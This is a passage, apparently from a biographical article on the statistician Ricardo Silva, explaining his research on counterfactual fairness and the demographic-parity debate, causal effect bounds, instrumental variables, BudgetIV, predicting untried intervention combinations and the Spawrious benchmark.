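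The team tested fairness by treating the model behind Fair K as true, generating data from it, and changing the race or sex of the simulated students. The Full and Unaware predictions changed with race but hardly changed with sex, because the fitted model gave sex little effect on grades or scores. This test cannot show that Fair K is fair in reality, because it assumes the model is correct. Kusner and colleagues replied that researchers normally assess causal methods this way, and left robustness to later work. They also acknowledged that even experiments on every variable could not fully verify a counterfactual model.

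### When the causal model may be wrong

Experts may disagree about the causal model. *When Worlds Collide*, also published in 2017 by Russell, Kusner and colleagues, explained why a prediction usually cannot be fair under every expert's model. Suppose one expert believes X = 2A + U and another believes X = A + U. For the driver with A = 1 and X = 5, the first expert's counterfactual has A = 0 and X = 3, and the second's has A = 0 and X = 4. A prediction that is fair under both models must be the same in all three cases, so drivers with A = 0 must get the same prediction whether X is 3 or 4. The same reasoning applies at every other value, so the prediction cannot rise steadily with X. With enough competing models, only a constant prediction is fair under all of them.

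Russell and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement. Under each model, changing the attribute may change the prediction by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their method minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for larger changes, summed over the models. They decided against averaging over the models, because a prediction could then be badly unfair under one or even all of them.

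Accuracy fell as the team tightened ε on the law-school data, using the models behind Fair K and Fair Add. The team also predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. With small δ, the method was clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and its accuracy approached that of an unconstrained prediction as ε grew. These results show that the compromise is workable, but the guarantee covers only the models on the list, and each experiment used just two. The loosest setting, δ = 0.5, allows a change larger than ε with a probability of up to one half.

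In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) treats such disagreement as part of the problem, since two people with different causal models can disagree about how far the same decisions violate the same criterion.

All the models on a list may also share an error. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, including Kusner and Silva, studied the case in which a hidden cause affects several of a person's features. In the analyst's model of the law-school example, race affects grades and exam scores, grades affect exam scores, and the remaining influences on grades and scores are independent. The team supposed instead that those influences have a correlation of p. They built a fair predictor from the analyst's model, used the model with correlated influences to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores,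 and measured the average squared change in the prediction.

Since p cannot be determined from the data, the method reports the worst unfairness for each limit on its size, and experts must judge which limits are plausible. For the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the second. In another experiment, they predicted the health of British health-service staff from three measures of satisfaction at work, with race as the protected attribute, and found a similar pattern.

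In both experiments, the fair predictor scored as less unfair than ordinary predictors at every level of confounding, but the team measured the two differently. They scored an ordinary predictor by the squared difference between its predictions and the fair predictor's, not by how much its predictions changed when race changed. An ordinary predictor could score as unfair simply because it was more accurate, so this comparison is weak evidence that the fair predictor is the safer choice.

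### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the causal modelling behind counterfactual fairness achieves little more than demographic parity, a simpler criterion. Their paper, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2023, has two main proofs. The first starts with a counterfactually fair prediction based on background factors. Those factors are independent of the protected attribute, so the predictions are too, which is demographic parity. The second starts with a prediction that satisfies demographic parity, relabels it as an estimated background factor, and uses that factor as the prediction. Changing the attribute does not change the factor, so the prediction counts as counterfactually fair.

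In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva accepted the first proof only for the simplest case. Demographic parity can fail if a prediction uses variables that are associated with the attribute but not affected by it. Country of birth, for example, may be associated with race through ancestry. The path-specific version has no simple connection to demographic parity either. The four had discussed the link in an appendix in 2017, though Silva conceded that the discussion should have been clearer.

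Silva gave a counterexample to the second proof. In it, each person has two potential test scores, X₀ if A = 0 and X₁ if A = 1. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. (Silva's note sets the means to 1, but its formulas fit means of 0. The argument works either way.) If the prediction is the person's actual score, it has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

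Suppose a person has A = 0 and a score of 2. Had A been 1, the score would have come from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the score would still be 2, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the expected score is 1, and if ρ = −1, the score is exactly −2. No experiment can reveal ρ, because both scores can never be observed for the same person. The counterexample shows that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

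Silva then examined a case that seems to favour Rosenblatt and Witter. If X = A + ε, and a person's ε is the same whatever the value of A, a linear prediction with demographic parity can depend only on X − A, which equals ε, so the prediction is also counterfactually fair. But this assumes that ε stays the same, and no experiment could distinguish that model from one in which each value of A has its own ε.

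Silva argues that the second proof mistakenly treats a relabelled prediction as a real cause of someone's features. Rosenblatt and Witter had stated that they were free to choose the causal model, and cited an earlier result that demographic parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. The weaker claim that still holds is that, for any prediction with demographic parity, someone can construct a causal model that fits the data and makes the prediction counterfactually fair. But another model can fit the same data and make the prediction unfair, so this gives no reason to think that the prediction is actually fair.

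Rosenblatt and Witter also reported that two simple algorithms beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. But in place of one of the three, they used a predictor that merely omits the protected attributes, the approach the 2017 paper argued against.

Later work mostly fits Silva's account. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without confounding, which is the implication that Silva accepted. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) establishes a closer link. Under a particular causal model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a further variable. Calculating that variable requires causal assumptions, and the counterfactual uses newly drawn chance influences instead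 of the person's own. However, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter for the full equivalence without mentioning the rebuttal.

### Race as a cause, and who is in the data

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different, an objection Silva called an "old favorite zombie" in 2024. Rosenblatt and Witter cite a 2021 paper by Kasirzadeh and Smart, who argued that some social categories may not allow such counterfactual changes. Before that paper appeared, Kusner and colleagues had answered that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For instance, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that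 an employer perceives.

The reply works well for a single decision such as a job application. It is less convincing for the law-school model, in which race affects grades through years of schooling and family life. An analyst would have to specify which of those experiences the counterfactual changes, and the model's single arrow from race to grades does not show this.

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) raised a different objection in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*. Evans was Silva's collaborator on the witness rule. Their objection concerned selection, where the data include only people who passed some earlier filter. In their example, as Silva quotes it, a disability halves the time people can study. Those who still manage to apply to law school are probably exceptional. Yet their counterfactuals without the disability would look like average applicants,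 so a counterfactually fair predictor would treat them as average.

Silva disagreed. If two applicants have the same score, only the first has the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's score, then the first would have scored at least as well without it and the second would have scored no better with it. Any prediction that rises with both potential scores, with and without the disability, must therefore rank the first applicant at least as high as the second.

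This is correct, but "at least as high" includes a tie. Suppose the disability lowers everyone's score by 10 points, but only exceptional people with the disability apply, so applicants with and without it have the same average score. A model fitted to applicants alone would show no effect of the disability. It would give both applicants the same potential scores and prediction, which is the result Fawkes and colleagues feared. Silva's argument shows that an analyst with a correct causal model can identify the exceptional applicant, but not that the analyst could learn such a model from selected data. He agreed that selection is an extremely important problem, and noted that the 2018 review, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, had already mentioned some of its challenges.

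Silva also rejected their claim that counterfactual fairness requires every cause of a protected attribute to be protected. "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) explicitly allows predictions to use such causes, but it also recommends that analysts normally protect them. Silva took responsibility for the confusing paragraph.

### Fair predictions and unfair outcomes

Silva considered it a more fundamental criticism that a fair prediction may help someone get into university or get a loan, but the same disadvantages may continue afterwards and make failure more likely. He argued that institutions should share the burden of failure, for example through public funds or easier transfers between degree programmes, and that the main questions are social rather than technical.

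The four had already addressed part of this problem in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which considers outcomes that depend on both a decision and circumstances outside the decision-maker's control. In the paper's example, two equally qualified people of different races live in the same neighbourhood, and a housing agency can pay for one of them to move. The one who stays suffers as the neighbourhood declines.

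| Who receives the subsidy | Later income, majority-race person | Later income, minority-race person |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-race person | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Minority-race person | $60,000 | $50,000 |

Total income is $110,000 either way, so an agency that maximises the total has no reason to prefer either choice. The team added a limit on counterfactual privilege, the amount by which a person's expected benefit exceeds what it would have been if their race were different. Treating the two people as each other's counterfactuals, they calculated a privilege of $90,000 if the majority-race person moves and −$10,000 if the other person moves. But they calculated this only for the person who receives the subsidy. In the second case, the majority-race person has a privilege of $10,000, so a limit of zero would rule out both choices.

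They then applied the method to 345 New York City high schools, with a hypothetical budget for calculus courses at 25 of them. The aim was to increase the share of students who take college entrance exams, and the model allowed students to take classes at nearby schools. With no limit on privilege, all but two courses went to majority-white schools. With a strict limit, the courses went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools. These results were calculated from a model rather than observed in a trial. The counterfactuals also imagine schools whose students are all of one race, which the team chose to capture the largest effect race could have.

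Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, which Silva co-wrote and which appeared at a conference in 2024, avoided imagining a change of race at all. They asked how much a decision-maker can reduce disparities with the actions actually available. For an action a, a protected attribute s and other features x, they split the expected outcome into three parts:

E[Y | a, s, x] = f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x).

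The decision-maker cannot change f, and h does not depend on the protected attribute, so the first of their two constraints limits the difference between groups in the average of g. A company could use this constraint to find recruitment campaigns that work about equally well for every group, although any disparity in f would remain.

Their second constraint requires the gain from a new policy to have the same distribution in every group. This would suit an update to a health app that should not widen existing gaps. Nobody experiences both the old and the new policy, so no one can observe an individual's gain. The team therefore used partial identification, calculating upper and lower bounds on the distribution of gains. Even these bounds depend on assuming that each person's outcomes under the two policies follow a joint normal distribution.

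## Professor at UCL: causal bounds, untried interventions and robust prediction

UCL promoted Silva to professor between late 2019 and January 2023. An undated biography on the events site Meetup lists him as an associate professor, and the same page mentions a paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar program that appeared in Nature in late 2019. By January 2023, UCL ELLIS was calling him a professor. According to the Meetup biography, his fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute began in 2016.

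Silva holds an Open Fellowship for 2023 to 2027 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The grant has supported work on finding the range of causal effects that data allow, as in *Stochastic Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects* (Padh, Zeitler and colleagues, 2022). It has also supported work on predicting the result of interventions that nobody has tried together, as in *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023), and paid for Jialin Yu, who worked with Silva on this problem. In September 2023, Silva advertised a further EPSRC-funded post in machine learning for causal inference, lasting up to 32 months from January 2024 (*Research fellow, University College London*).

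In 2018 Silva and Amir Globerson were programme chairs of the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), according to UAI's *Organizing Committee* (2018). One of the two general chairs was Gal Elidan, whose FindHidden method Silva, as a doctoral student, had tested against his own. The conference accepted 104 of 337 submissions and had more than 350 participants. UAI (2018) described the meeting as its largest so far. Silva has also been a senior area chair at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

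More recently, Silva's work has moved closer to medicine. CHAI, a research hub for causal AI in health, lists six papers he co-wrote on its page *Delivering World-Class Science*. In October 2025 he spoke at an Oxford workshop on causal AI in primary care, according to OxTalks.

Two collaborators have been especially important in this period. Niki Kilbertus, who led the 2019 study of counterfactual fairness and hidden confounding, now works in Munich. David Watson, of King's College London, has written papers with Silva since 2021.

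### Bounds for continuous treatments

The ranges that Silva and Evans calculated for the flu vaccine applied to yes-or-no variables. Many treatments, such as the dose of a drug, can take any value on a scale. Researchers often study these treatments with an instrumental variable, like the reminder letter in the flu study.

In the simplest case, the outcome is Y = θX + e, where X is the treatment, θ is its effect, and e is everything else that affects the outcome. Hidden causes may connect X with e, so comparing outcomes at high and low doses would be misleading. But the instrument Z is unrelated to e, so cov(Z, Y) = θ cov(Z, X), and dividing cov(Z, Y) by cov(Z, X) gives θ. For example, if a change in the instrument raises the average dose by 2 units and the average outcome by 6, each unit of the drug raises the outcome by 3.

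Many machine-learning methods replace θX with a flexible curve but still add e separately, and so assume that a given change in dose has the same effect on everyone. Kilbertus, Kusner and Silva (2020), in *A Class of Algorithms for General Instrumental Variable Models*, objected that researchers cannot test this assumption. But they could not just drop it, because if a continuous treatment may affect people in any way, the data are compatible with any average effect.

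Their solution lets the analyst choose how complicated the effect may be. A response function gives one person's outcome at every level of the treatment, with everything else about that person held fixed. They write it as

f_θ(x) = θ₁ψ₁(x) + θ₂ψ₂(x) + … + θ_Kψ_K(x).

The analyst chooses the functions ψ in advance. With 1 and x, every person's response is a straight line, and adding x² allows a curve. The numbers θ differ between people, so the effect of the treatment can differ too. The algorithm then has four steps:

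1. Estimate how the treatment depends on the instrument, and build this into every model under consideration.
2. Keep θ independent of the instrument, but allow it to be related to the treatment that people actually receive. This relationship represents the hidden confounding.
3. Require each model to reproduce the mean and variance of the outcome at a series of instrument values, within a small tolerance.
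4. Among the models that meet this requirement, search for the one with the lowest average outcome at a chosen treatment level x*, and then for the one with the highest.

If η describes the distribution of θ, the last step is

minimise and maximise over η: E[Y | do(x*)] = ∫ f_θ(x*) p_η(θ) dθ.

The team tested the algorithm on simulated data with Y = 0.3X² − 1.5XC + e, where C is a hidden confounder with mean zero. The true average outcome at dose x is 0.3x², but the effect on each person depends on C, so methods that treat e as a separate added term use the wrong model. When confounding was weak and the instrument strong, the quadratic version gave a narrow range around the truth. When confounding was strong and the instrument weak, its range contained the truth but was very wide.

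The same experiment shows what happens when an analyst wrongly assumes linear relationships. With weak confounding, the algorithm found no linear model that fitted the data, which would alert the analyst to the mistake. With strong confounding, where the data were least informative, it found linear models that fitted, so the analyst would have had no warning, and the resulting range excluded the true effect.

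Kilbertus and his co-authors also used a 1995–96 survey of British family spending. The treatment was the logarithm of a household's total spending, the outcome was the share spent on food, and the instrument was the earnings of the head of the household. The ranges gave useful information about the direction and size of the effect, and widened as they allowed more flexible responses. The ranges still depend on earnings being a valid instrument, which they would not be if, for instance, people with higher earnings worked longer hours and therefore ate out more, whatever their total spending.

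### Several treatments at once

The 2020 algorithm handles one treatment at a time. Kirtan Padh and colleagues extended the approach to several continuous treatments and called it stochastic causal programming. In its general form, it minimises and maximises a causal effect over all models that respect the assumed causal graph and predict a distribution within a distance ε of the observed one. Padh was then a doctoral student with Kilbertus, and Silva was the host for an exchange. Padh's *Causal inference with fewer assumptions* describes the aim as letting practitioners choose how much to assume and adjusting the strength of the conclusion to match.

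The hidden causes are the main difficulty, because nobody knows how many there are or how they are distributed. Padh and colleagues avoid modelling them directly. With a single treatment, their method ranks each person's dose among people with the same instrument value, and treats people at the same rank as having similar hidden causes on average.

Suppose the instrument is a letter encouraging patients to take more of a drug. At one particular rank, patients without the letter take a dose of 1 and have an average outcome of 2, while those with the letter take a dose of 3 and have an average outcome of 4. What would the average outcome be at a dose of 2? If responses are straight lines, the answer is 3. If they can be quadratic, every curve of the form

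1 + x + c(x − 1)(x − 3)

passes through both points, and the outcome at a dose of 2 is 3 − c. The data give no information about c. If an expert is confident that c lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the outcome must be between 2.5 and 3.5. The actual method searches over all ranks together and averages the results. Its treatment of ranks is also an assumption, which would fail if the letter changed the order of the patients, for example by persuading the most cautious ones to take the highest doses.

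The method also works without an instrument when the treatment affects the outcome only through recorded intermediate variables. The outcome may share hidden causes with the treatment or with the intermediate variables, but the treatment and the intermediate variables must not share any.

In simulations, the ranges always contained the true effect and were more stable than those from an earlier method that used neural networks to model the full distribution of the hidden causes. The main weakness is that the search may stop before it finds the true minimum or maximum, which would make the range too narrow. To reduce this risk, the team ran each search five times and kept the most extreme result. The ranges also don't account for sampling error.

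### When some instruments are invalid

Geneticists often have many possible instruments. In Mendelian randomisation, they use genetic variants that affect a trait, such as cholesterol, to estimate that trait's effect on a disease. But a variant is an invalid instrument if it also affects the disease other than through the trait. Earlier work had shown that, in a linear model with one treatment, researchers can still find the effect if more than half of the variants are valid. In *BudgetIV* (2024), which appeared at a conference in 2025, Jordan Penn, Lee Gunderson, Gecia Bravo-Hermsdorff, Silva and Watson considered what researchers can learn when fewer are valid.

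For each candidate instrument Zᵢ, they calculate the covariance with the outcome that the treatment does not explain:

γᵢ = cov(Y, Zᵢ) − θ cov(X, Zᵢ).

For a valid instrument, γᵢ is zero at the true value of θ. The analyst sets a threshold for the size of γᵢ and a "budget", the minimum number of candidates that must stay within the threshold. The analyst can set several such pairs, such as at least 10 candidates with no violation and at least 20 with at most a small one, and does not have to say which candidates these are.

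Suppose four variants each have a covariance of 1 with the treatment, and their covariances with the outcome are 1, 1, 1.6 and 1.6. If at least two are valid, the effect must be either 1 or 1.6. If the threshold allows violations of up to 0.1, the effect lies between 0.9 and 1.1 or between 1.5 and 1.7. The effect cannot be 1.3, because all four variants would then exceed the threshold. The method therefore reports two separate ranges, where most methods would report one. *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments*, a 2024 paper by many of the same researchers, had instead limited the combined size of the violations, which always gives a single range.

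The team tested BudgetIV on 100,000 simulated observations with a true effect of 1. Of the 100 candidate instruments, 70 were invalid.

| Method | Estimated range | Contains true effect | Method's assumptions held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance weighting | 1.688 to 1.839 | No | No |
| MR-Median | 1.817 to 1.884 | No | No |
| MR-Egger | 1.680 to 1.898 | No | No |
| Mode-based estimate | 1.857 to 1.911 | No | Yes |
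| MASSIVE | 1.536 to 1.552 | No | Yes |
| BudgetIV | 0.914 to 1.160, or 1.705 to 2.403 | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods predictably failed because the simulation broke their assumptions. MASSIVE's result is more interesting because the method averages over plausible sets of valid instruments, yet its narrow range falls between BudgetIV's two ranges, where the effect would not lie under any of those sets.

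BudgetIV also depends on the budget. When the analyst required at least 45 valid instruments, no effect was compatible with the data, which would reveal the mistake. But when the analyst required between 34 and 44, the method returned a range that excluded the true effect, so an analyst who is moderately too optimistic can get a wrong answer without warning. The method is fast for a single effect, but the team advises against using it with more than ten candidate instruments when the effect has several parameters.

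### Combinations that nobody has tried

Researchers who can switch off any of ten genes have 1,024 possible combinations to test. They may have switched off each gene separately but want to know what happens when they switch off two together. In 2020 Silva and Sorawit Saengkyongam studied how to predict joint effects from experiments on single variables. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues later gave a more general answer, based on how interventions change a probability distribution.

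They assume that this distribution is a product of factors, and that the analyst knows which interventions change which factor. In the simplest case, each of two interventions changes its own factor:

p(x; σ₁, σ₂) ∝ f₁(x; σ₁) f₂(x; σ₂).

Here x is the result of the experiment, and σ₁ and σ₂ are 1 if the laboratory uses the corresponding intervention and 0 if it does not. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The unknown factors cancel out to give

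p(x; both) ∝ p(x; first) × p(x; second) / p(x; none).

Suppose the result is either 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 0.5 with no intervention, 0.6 with the first and 0.7 with the second.

| Result | None | First only | Second only | First × second / none | Both, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The two products add up to 1.08, so the model's prediction for both interventions is 0.84/1.08, or about 0.78. Adding the two increases would have given 0.80. With only two possible results, the model makes the same assumption as a logistic regression without an interaction term. The assumption becomes more useful when an experiment measures many variables, because the formula predicts their whole joint distribution.

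The prediction can fail if the two interventions change the same factor. For example, one drug might block the enzyme that activates the other. The effects of each drug alone would then not predict their combined effect, and the laboratory would have to test them together. The formula can also fail if a result is possible under some conditions but not others. For example, if a 1 never occurs without an intervention, the calculation divides by zero.

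Some interactions are manageable. Suppose there are three interventions, and the first and second share a factor, as do the second and third. Then

p(x; all three) ∝ p(x; first and second) × p(x; second and third) / p(x; second).

The laboratory needs to test each interacting pair, but not all three interventions together. If the first and third also share a factor, it needs results from all seven other conditions. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues derived a system of equations that shows whether the missing result can be calculated from products and ratios of the available ones. Their approach allows causal cycles, so it can apply to cells in which proteins regulate one another in loops.

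They tested it with data on signalling proteins in cells and on a simulated network of bacterial genes. For the proteins, they used results from no intervention and from four single interventions to predict the other 11 combinations. For the genes, they used ten single interventions to predict all 45 pairs. Neither source included the combinations, so the team trained simulators to supply correct answers for checking the predictions. Some versions of the method predicted well with both kinds of simulator. But a standard machine-learning algorithm that ignored the structure did surprisingly well on the genes, where the effects of interventions were closer to additive.

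Both kinds of simulator satisfied the assumption about factors, so the experiments show that the method can make good predictions when its assumption holds, but not how often real cells satisfy it. Researchers can check the assumption against combinations they have already tested, but must assume it holds for untested ones.

In *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions* (2024), Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues extended the problem to sequences of actions over time, such as closing schools for a month during a pandemic or promoting a podcast to a particular user for a week. They split the effect of a sequence into modules and worked out which data would be enough to predict the effect of a new sequence. They also compared the model with flexible methods that lack this structure, to show how the structure helps when data are sparse.

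### Prediction when conditions change

Silva has also worked on image classifiers that fail when conditions change. Suppose every corgi in the training pictures is on a beach and every labrador is in snow. A classifier can score perfectly by recognising sand and snow, and then mistake a corgi in snow for a labrador. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) created a benchmark, *Spawrious*, to measure this problem.

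Spawrious has one-to-one and many-to-many tests, each with easy, medium and hard versions. In the one-to-one tests, each breed is associated with one background, as in the example above. In the many-to-many tests, a group of breeds is associated with a group of backgrounds. For instance, corgis and bulldogs might appear on beaches or in deserts, while labradors and dachshunds appear in snow or jungle. Earlier benchmarks had either become too easy or lacked many-to-many tests.

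The team used ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to test leading methods for preventing this kind of error. None exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version, and the mistakes showed that the classifiers were relying on backgrounds. ResNet50 dates from 2015, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun later found, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), that the best methods on one benchmark of this type can do badly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended task. By that standard, Spawrious is most relevant to tasks in which the background is the misleading feature.

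Silva also co-wrote a 2024 paper on dual risk minimisation, which ML Anthology lists under NeurIPS. The method is meant to keep a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular task, reliable when conditions change.

A classifier that passes such tests is robust to changes in the data, whereas the work on bounds aims for robustness to wrong causal assumptions. Researchers can test the first kind by collecting pictures with new backgrounds and counting the errors. They cannot test the second kind in the same way, because an invalid instrument can give the same wrong answer in every new sample. For example, estimates of a drug's effect might be similar in ten hospitals and still be wrong if the same hidden cause biases them all.

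Kilbertus and colleagues warned in the broader impact statement of their 2020 paper that even a slight violation of an assumption can reverse a conclusion, and that their own method could contribute to harmful decisions, such as not treating a patient who needs treatment. They also noted that the method would reproduce any bias in its data against particular groups. They recommended that experts in the relevant field examine the assumptions before anyone acts on the results, and suggested widening the bounds to allow for biased data. The statement does not take a position on AI regulation.
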